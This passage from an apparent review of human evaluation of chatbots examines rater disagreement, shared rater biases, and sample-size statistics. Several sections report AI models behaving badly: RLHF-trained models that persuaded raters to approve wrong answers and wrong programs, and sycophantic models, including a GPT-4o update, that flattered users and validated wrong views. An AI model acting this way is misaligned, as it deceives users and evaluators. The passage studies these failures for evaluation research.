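Six models may keep their order only because they are far enough apart. Jha estimated how far by measuring how much each model's win rate changed between the pools. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models trade places if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. For $K$ evenly spaced models with a gap of $g$ points, the chance that at least one pair swaps is then roughly

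$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)^{K-1},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reproduces the published estimates to within rounding:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The estimate of 0.86 for ten models assumes that they span the same range of win rates as the six, and that changes in win rate are independent and normally distributed, with the spread measured on the six. It also assumes that the models are evenly spaced, which is cautious because even spacing makes a swap least likely for a given range. Part of the measured spread must be due to chance, but probably not most of it. If the comparisons were divided evenly, each model had about 3,500, and chance would move its win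 rate by only about one point.

Jha's main check on the method does not work. Repeatedly resampling the items changed the real six-model ranking in 28.2% of cases, which Jha takes to confirm the formula's 28.1%. But the formula's figure assumes evenly spaced models, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculates that the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, so the whole ranking had at least a 38% chance of changing. Putting all five gaps into the formula gives about 62%. The resampling started from these two pools' actual votes, which happened to preserve the order, while the formula treats the change of pool as a fresh draw each time.

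The 0.86 is therefore a rough projection, although the reasoning behind it is sound. When more models share a range of scores, neighbouring models are closer together and another rater pool can reorder them more easily. When only two models are compared, the size of the lead matters more, because a change of two or three points in the win rate could reverse a 51% win but not InstructGPT's 85%. Individual verdicts differ far more between pools than rankings do, so the choice of pool matters more to anyone who uses the labels one by one, for instance to train a grader.

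### Why some clinicians agree and others don't

Expert raters can disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the crowd. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues hardly agreed about chatbot responses, with ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295 on the eight factors. By contrast, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who used VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide.

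| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 single responses to invented prompts | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Suicide, psychosis, addiction and other conditions | Suicide risk, from none to immediate |
| Rubric | Eight factors, with a description of each level | Five dimensions, scored through 30 specific criteria |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | Best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant |
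| Raters | Three psychiatrists with deliberately varied approaches | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then feedback after each 30 conversations |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all ratings pooled | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The last row shows that the choice of statistic is not the main explanation. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, and it was lower than their pooled ICC of 0.27. Bentley and colleagues' result hardly changed when they used a version of alpha for ordered ratings or removed ratings that followed automatically from an earlier answer.

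Differences in the responses being rated probably explain some of the gap. The psychiatrists' average scores for harm were between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so they had few dangerous responses to tell apart from safe ones. Ratings in the VERA-MH study were more evenly spread, with 31% "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm". The psychiatrists' low reliability may therefore have partly the same cause as the low reliability of the surgeons who gave most answers full marks, though neither paper tests this.

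The evidence that the rubric mattered is stronger. It is easier to judge whether a chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts than whether it was warm. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast among their experts, whose median kappa was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the person's feelings and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. Specific criteria still leave some disagreement. In VERA-MH, the worst fault determines the rating for a dimension, so two clinicians who differ on a single criterion can give very different ratings. In 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

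The raters' backgrounds probably mattered too. All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and risk policies may have raised the clinicians' agreement. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists who differed in speciality and in the patients they treated. Feedback during the VERA-MH study is a weaker explanation for the clinicians' agreement, because alpha was already 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, before any feedback between batches. The initial training may still have helped.

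Because so much differed at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Giving the VERA-MH form to clinicians from several employers would show how much of the 0.77 depends on the clinicians sharing an employer. Until then, the 0.77 is best read as agreement among trained colleagues applying their own company's rubric. The same caution applies to the agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, whose training OpenAI did not describe.

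Raters differed even within the VERA-MH group. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. When the three split two against one, the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with about 38 expected by chance. "Clinician" is too broad a label for a rater pool, whether the psychologists applied the rubric more consistently or their colleagues varied more among themselves.

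### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after they had finished rating. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was lenient if it could not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and saw a cold but safe response as a failure if it drove the user away. C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. The psychiatrists also had to imagine who was reading the response, and B pointed out that a colleague might imagine someone else.

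The ratings fit this account in part. C gave 92% of responses a 2 for "boundaries", the factor on which C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4. The correlation between empathy and boundaries scores also varied by psychiatrist, from 0.90 for B to 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C.

Jafari and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say that one psychiatrist's high scores for boundaries went with low scores from the others. They base this on an alpha of −0.20, but alpha can be negative merely because some raters are stricter than others. If two raters gave every response a 4 and a third gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater scored any response above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall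 together. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 adds little to a comparison of two models, whichever model is better.

The paper also misreads C's harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. The rubric gives 5 to the safest responses, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood were the most lenient of the three. C was strict about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm, which doesn't fit the generally strict outlook the paper describes.

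Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was a matter of principle and that more training would not remove it. The interviews support this well for boundaries, where A and C stated incompatible standards, but less well for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves, and people who explain their scores afterwards may make their scoring sound more systematic than it was. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were also highly correlated (0.91), which suggests that they sometimes gave an overall impression instead of applying the rubric.

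### Raters' backgrounds and values

Raters from the same profession can disagree because of their values, and so can members of the public. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The reported differences are most likely differences in odds, because they come from a cumulative link model. The last column converts them into shares of ratings above a given point on the scale, assuming that half of the comparison group's ratings are above that point.

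| Groups | Quality | Reported difference | Share above the same point, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

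These are differences between group averages, and people within a group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group that Ali and colleagues examined by gender, politics or ethnicity. Other studies confirm that a person's background predicts their ratings poorly. In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings of harm, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variance came from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) looks only at the variance between raters, of which demographics explained 5.25% on average across several safety datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports low agreement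 in the DICES ratings (alpha 0.24) and only a weak link with demographics.

Small average differences between groups of raters can hide large ones on particular items. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed ratings from 252 people, including the DICES raters. In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. A majority vote of three raters would flag the reply about 30% of the time if all three were White and about 78% if all three were Black. Homan and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and with so few raters the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

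Across the whole collection, race alone made no clear difference to ratings after controlling for other characteristics, but some combinations of race with other characteristics did. For instance, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations unsafe. The paper is inconsistent about age. Its text describes older raters as less likely to answer "safe", but a chart caption describes them as less likely to answer "unsafe".

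When the same people judge both models, the mix of raters can change the winner only if groups prefer different models, not if some groups merely rate both models more strictly. Suppose that 56% of younger raters and 46% of older ones prefer the new model. It then wins overall only if more than 40% of the raters are younger.

Petrova and colleagues measured how much demographic groups differ in the models they prefer. Their participants, from the United States and Britain, talked to two of 28 models at once and chose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the age groups still agreed substantially. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18–34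 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Their study is weaker evidence about safety, because participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Most ordinary conversations probably contained no safety problem to judge.

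### Experts or the people affected

One response to this disagreement is to let experts decide. Bentley and colleagues do this for mental health, treating clinicians' judgment as the reference that any safety test has to match. The case for relying on experts is strongest for harms that users cannot see. Psychiatrist A gave the example of a response that reassures someone they are fine, which may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. That person might well rate the response highly. Users are also unlikely to know whether advice about a medicine is wrong.

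Some qualities, however, depend on how the person receives the response. Kumar and colleagues had support seekers' own ratings of how understood or cared for they felt. On six of nine measures, the crowd's ratings were closer to these than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowd's and the seekers' ratings and made them look alike. This is possible because the kind of kappa they used is higher when raters use the same part of the scale. A correlation is not affected by how generous raters are, so it would show whether the crowd was also better at telling which responses had helped. Even if the crowd was not, an expert's judgment that a response is unempathetic does not show that its recipient felt ignored.

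Jafari and colleagues add an argument about who bears the consequences. Strict boundaries may protect people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but they may also drive away those who have no other support. Psychiatrists can estimate both risks, but they are not trained to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Patients, carers and peer-support workers have a claim to be heard on that decision, although Jafari and colleagues expect including them to increase disagreement.

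Experts and recipients should judge different aspects of an answer, because experts are better placed to say whether it is accurate or dangerous, and recipients to say whether they felt heard. When their judgments conflict, as with a false reassurance that users like, developers should report the two results separately, because averaging the scores would hide the conflict. Whoever sets the safety threshold should explain which risks they accepted and whom they consulted.

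VERA-MH divides the work in a similar way. People with experience of suicidal thoughts or mental illness were among those who commented on the rubric, and clinicians then applied it. But language models played the users, so no real user could report whether the chatbot had helped. Studies with real users could collect such reports right after the conversation and again some weeks later, when users could also say whether they had sought care.

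## Errors that raters share

Patients, clinicians and crowd workers notice different things, but nearly everyone is prone to some of the same mistakes. A confident tone makes a false statement easier to believe, and most people like to hear that they are right. Raters may therefore favour one model over another only because it sounds more confident or agrees more readily, and adding more raters won't correct this bias.

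Suppose that each judgment of the new model's lead over the old one is the sum of the true lead, an error $b$ that all raters share, and an individual error that varies from one judgment to the next and averages zero. If individual errors have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent judgments has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Collecting more judgments shrinks the second term but not the first. In the table, the two models are equally good, but raters like the new model's tone, which adds 0.3 points to its lead. Individual errors have a standard deviation of one point.

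| Judgments | True lead | Expected measured lead | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.32 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

The smallest study is inconclusive, while the largest wrongly finds that one model is clearly ahead. A second laboratory with new raters would probably get the same wrong result. Unlike general leniency, this kind of shared error doesn't cancel out when two models are compared, because it favours whichever model has more of some irrelevant quality.

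### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some answers came with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, others with one to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked about 60 answers per instruction themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

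| Hidden instruction | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the researchers found errors twice as often in the assertive answers. The rise in the last column could be due to chance because the column has so few answers, but the gap between the columns in the last two rows is too large to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't neutral, since they knew what they were testing and an answer's tone can't be hidden from its reader.

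Combining the crowd workers' marks by majority vote probably widened the gap, because the vote discards errors that only a minority of raters noticed. Each answer had four raters. If each rater independently noticed 30% of the errors, the majority would flag only about 22% of them (counting a tie as half), close to the 21% that the middle row implies.

The raters were not careless. In a first experiment with the same kind of task, raters passed the attention checks and agreed fairly well about factual errors (Gwet's AC1 was 0.64). But checking facts takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when an answer sounds confident.

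Assertive answers also tend to get higher overall scores. When separate groups rated assertiveness and quality, the two correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. But in the first experiment, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did. Raters could therefore prefer a new model that refuses less often but makes up more facts.

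### Length and formatting

The largest collections of evidence on length come from public websites where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. One of them, LMArena, now called Arena, estimates how much style matters by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = q_A - q_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $z$ is a feature such as length, on a standardised scale, and $\gamma$ is its association with votes. Arena found that length mattered most, followed by formatting, which mattered much less. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient was 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. A coefficient of 0.238 means that one more unit of length raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 56%. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about the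 same as headings, and emoji made almost no difference.

In newer votes from the French site compar:IA, formatting is hard to separate from length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that bold type went with 20.4% higher odds of winning in an analysis of formatting alone, but 11.0% higher odds once the analysis included length and language. Longer answers tend to use more bold type and lists, so a model with well-formatted answers may be winning partly on length.

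A link between length and votes doesn't prove that voters made errors, because longer answers may contain more useful information. If formatting only distracted voters, correcting for it should bring the ranking closer to the models' results on tests of ability. In the French data, the correction moved the ranking slightly further from all of these tests and slightly closer to LMArena's rankings, though none of the shifts was large enough to rule out chance.

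Length and quality are also hard to separate in experiments. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the original judgments could not show which quality raters preferred. The researchers later reversed the lengths, but they had to generate new answers to do so, which may have changed the quality too. The chatbot test by Smith and colleagues isolates length better because only the minimum reply length differed, but some raters may have had good reason to want the extra detail.

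### Flattery and agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to flatter its users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on raters in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read one reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to either endorse or criticise their behaviour.

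| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

The figures are differences on seven-point scales between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism. Endorsement made people less willing to apologise, but they rated it higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

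Making the reply's tone machine-like instead of warm did not reduce its effect on people's judgment of the dispute. People rated the reply lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed them just as much. Telling raters the source of a reply is therefore unlikely to protect them from its influence.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so it's unclear how much people rewarded flattery and how much they punished criticism. The third experiment also had no outside verdict on who was in the wrong, and some participants probably deserved the endorsement they got. The first two are better evidence of error, if one accepts the forum's verdict.

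In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

People may not notice how far a model goes in agreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two versions were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly, and one was given no such instructions. The researchers tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version did so 81.9% of the time. Separately, 200 people each discussed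 policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Lead over the objective version in respect (1–5 scale) | Lead in satisfaction (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The objective version was the most accurate but received the lowest ratings. Among the other three, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 8.7% with no significant change in ratings. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the objective version and might not notice a problem with the strongly flattering one.

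The accuracy figures come from quiz questions, while the ratings come from discussions of opinion, so no participant preferred a false answer to a true one. The instructions may also have made the objective version sound colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people might have accepted the same disagreement from a warmer chatbot.

### What happens when training rewards approval

Raters' weaknesses matter more if a model's training has already exploited them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. This tends to strengthen any quality that people rate too highly, and the same kind of people then judge the trained model.

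Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared raters' verdicts with known answers before and after models were trained with RLHF. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

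| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

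The models' answers became barely more correct. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. After training, models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. An ordinary evaluation, which has no known answers to compare against, would have shown three improvements.

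Later work disputes how the models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training on Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

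Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they withheld the passage deliberately, because people with little time can't check long documents either. They add that many companies also cut long texts. That may be true, but a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer. The original paper also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

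The critics reran one of the three experiments and did not repeat any of the human judgments. They also doubt that the faults they found in the programming task explain most of the effect seen there. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But however the models learned to write persuasive arguments, the study is still good evidence about raters, who approved more wrong answers when the arguments were more persuasive, even with the full passage in front of them.

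*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After a model was trained on feedback, an evaluator gave the top mark to more than 80% of its answers, a rise of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the model's answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding users' approval has led a released product to mislead people. The best-documented case of a model that learned to please users is an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

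OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy.

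The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. The company then released it because users had liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its A/B test then counted the same kind of clicks. If people click thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks makes the model agree more, and the extra agreement raises its score in the test. A larger A/B test would probably have made it easier to mistake sycophancy for improvement.

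The account comes from OpenAI, whose decision was at fault, and it includes no figures for the size of the A/B test or of users' preference. It also omits how often expert testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their warning deserved at the time. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

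### Which remedies people have tested

Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy, but the least tested of the four considered here. Wen and colleagues' raters used their full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes. This rules out laziness as the explanation, but an extra 18 seconds doesn't show what an extra hour would do. The known answers to the reading questions came from people without a time limit, so more time probably does help, but none of these studies randomly assigned some raters more time.

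Tools for checking facts have had disappointing results, though again without a control group. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the raters still missed most of the errors the researchers found. Some may have ignored the instruction, since they earned only 60 pence for checking two answers against a list of faults. The students could run each program, but they tended to write a few simple tests, which the trained model's wrong programs often passed. Raters still made mistakes when Wen and colleagues paid them twice as much for a correct verdict on a question as for a wrong one.

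Researchers can better measure how much raters miss by planting errors and counting how many the raters catch. Hosking and colleagues planted answers to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This shows that the raters were paying attention, but a mismatched answer is far easier to spot than a wrong date in a confidently written paragraph.

With subtler errors, the method could correct a comparison as well as check it. If raters catch a share $s$ of planted errors and wrongly flag a share $f$ of sound answers, and they flag a share $o$ of a model's answers overall, then the model's true error rate is about

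$$p = \frac{o - f}{s - f}.$$

In this invented example, raters never flag a sound answer:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters flag | 8% | 5% |
| Planted errors that they catch | 40% | 20% |
| Estimated true error rate | 20% | 25% |

A new model can seem more accurate than an old one while making more errors, if raters catch its errors only half as often. Researchers can check for this by planting known errors and measuring how many the raters catch. They need to plant errors in both models' answers, in each model's own style, because applying a single catch rate to both would leave the ranking unchanged. The estimated error counts will still be too low if planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

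The fourth remedy is to ask raters separately whether an answer is true and whether it is appealing. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from raters who had first checked for specific errors with scores from raters who had not. Scores from the first group followed the errors more closely, so the checklist changed what people took into account.

Asking separate questions doesn't fully separate the two judgments. When raters saw an answer that belonged to another prompt, they also rated it as less factual, although its facts were no worse than before. Their bad impression of the answer seems to have affected their other ratings. Asking about truth also doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. Flattery may be easier to ask about, because it is visible in the conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people read a conversation in which a chatbot either flattered or challenged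 someone, and rated its sycophancy separately from its empathy, trustworthiness and quality of information. A similar question in OpenAI's A/B test might have measured the problem that made expert testers vaguely uneasy.

### When approval is the right measure

Raters' enjoyment of a response is sometimes a sign of quality rather than a bias. A birthday poem is good mostly because the person who asked for it likes it. Similarly, how long an explanation should be and whether it should use bullet points depend mostly on what the reader likes. OpenAI made a related point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* when it withdrew the update, conceding that no single default personality can suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

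Some users defend behaviour that researchers call sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and found that 9.96% were positive about the behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concern. Some defenders compared it to psychotherapists' techniques. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, but the split is a reason not to assume that everyone who likes validation has been fooled.

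Measures of sycophancy can also penalise good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), human-written replies were reworded to begin by showing the other person that they had been heard. A standard measure then flagged almost every reworded reply as validating or more positive. A model that learned to reply this way before disagreeing would look worse on such a measure, though raters would have good reason to prefer it.

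People who chose the sycophantic chatbot over two others were more likely than the rest to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that some of them knowingly put feeling understood ahead of getting useful advice. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbots' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. If agreeable feedback does not make the emails worse, writers can reasonably choose the chatbot they are most comfortable with.

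Approval is weaker evidence when the user can't see what is wrong with a response or when the harm falls on someone else. Both were true in Cheng and colleagues' study. Participants mistook endorsement for objectivity, and the person who might have received an apology didn't rate the responses. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. A developer can reasonably cite users' approval as evidence that a new model has a better manner, but showing that it is more truthful or less harmful requires a check that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased.

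## How many items and raters are needed, and how votes are combined

A study has to be large enough to make random error smaller than the difference the study is meant to detect. Random error shrinks as a study grows, unlike the errors that raters share.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good models. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, they need about

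$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

independent comparisons, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a win rate of 55%, $n$ is 783. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simpler version, $n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2/4\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the lead over 50%. It gives 785, and makes it easy to see that halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons.

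The papers that Mei and colleagues checked had a median of 170 items. A study with 170 comparisons needs a true win rate of about 61% to have 80% power. If the true rate is 55%, the study will detect the difference about one time in four. The studies that do detect it will exaggerate it, because no observed win rate below 57.5% is significant. On average they will report a win rate of about 60%, which is a lead of 10 points over an even split when the true lead is 5. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) had already warned of such exaggeration. In its simulations, the most common design at a 2019 conference, with three raters and 100 items, usually had too little power unless one system led by a fifth of the rating scale.

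Finding no difference between two models does not show that they are equally good. If 170 comparisons split evenly, the 95% interval for the new model's win rate runs from 42.5% to 57.5%, so the new model could still be clearly worse. Small leads are common enough to matter. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, Lee found six within ten points of an even split. Detecting the lead in a typical one of those six pairs with 90% power would take about 500 votes.

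### Many judgments from the same rater

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but most raters make many. If each makes $m$, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the study needs more comparisons by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, $D$ is 1.95.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed | With 20 per rater and a correlation of 0.05 |
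|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 | 38,259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,526 |
| 60% | 194 | 378 |
| 70% | 47 | 91 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that if each rater judged thousands of pairs, the new model's win rate would vary across raters with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and some raters would clearly prefer the old model.

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't fully make up for having too few raters. However many comparisons $R$ raters make, they are worth fewer than $R/\rho$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If that correlation is 0.05, ten raters provide the equivalent of fewer than 200 independent comparisons, and at least 40 raters are necessary to reach the 783 needed to detect a 55% win rate.

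Lee checked Chatbot Arena for correlated votes and found that they made almost no difference. But the check covered votes on the same prompt, and people there rarely submit the same prompt twice, so it doesn't rule out correlation between several votes by one person.

### Prompts, raters and repeated outputs

A study's result could have been different with other prompts, with other raters, or with other answers from the same models, since a language model usually gives a different answer each time. Suppose that every rater scores both models' answers to each prompt, and the result is the new model's average lead. Its variance is roughly

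$$\frac{\sigma^2_{prompts}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{outputs}}{NG} + \frac{\sigma^2_{raters}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{error}}{J},$$

with $N$ prompts, $G$ answers per model to each prompt, $R$ raters and $J$ judgments in total. Here $\sigma^2_{raters}$ measures how much raters differ in their preference for the new model, since general leniency cancels out.

In a hypothetical study, five raters judge one answer from each model to each of 100 prompts, and the new model leads by 0.2 points. The four variances are 0.40, 0.24, 0.09 and 1.00.

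| Method | 95% interval for the lead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 500 judgments as independent | 0.08 to 0.32 | Most of the uncertainty from prompts, outputs and raters |
| Average the five judgments of each prompt, then compare prompts | 0.02 to 0.38 | The choice of raters |
| Allow for both prompts and raters | −0.12 to 0.52 | None of the three |

The ordinary interval, in either of the first two forms, makes the lead look significant. It describes what would happen if these five people judged new prompts, but the claim is usually about people in general. The third interval should be even wider, because five people give a poor estimate of how much raters vary. If 50 raters made ten judgments each, the total would still be 500, but the margin would narrow from about ±0.32 to ±0.20.

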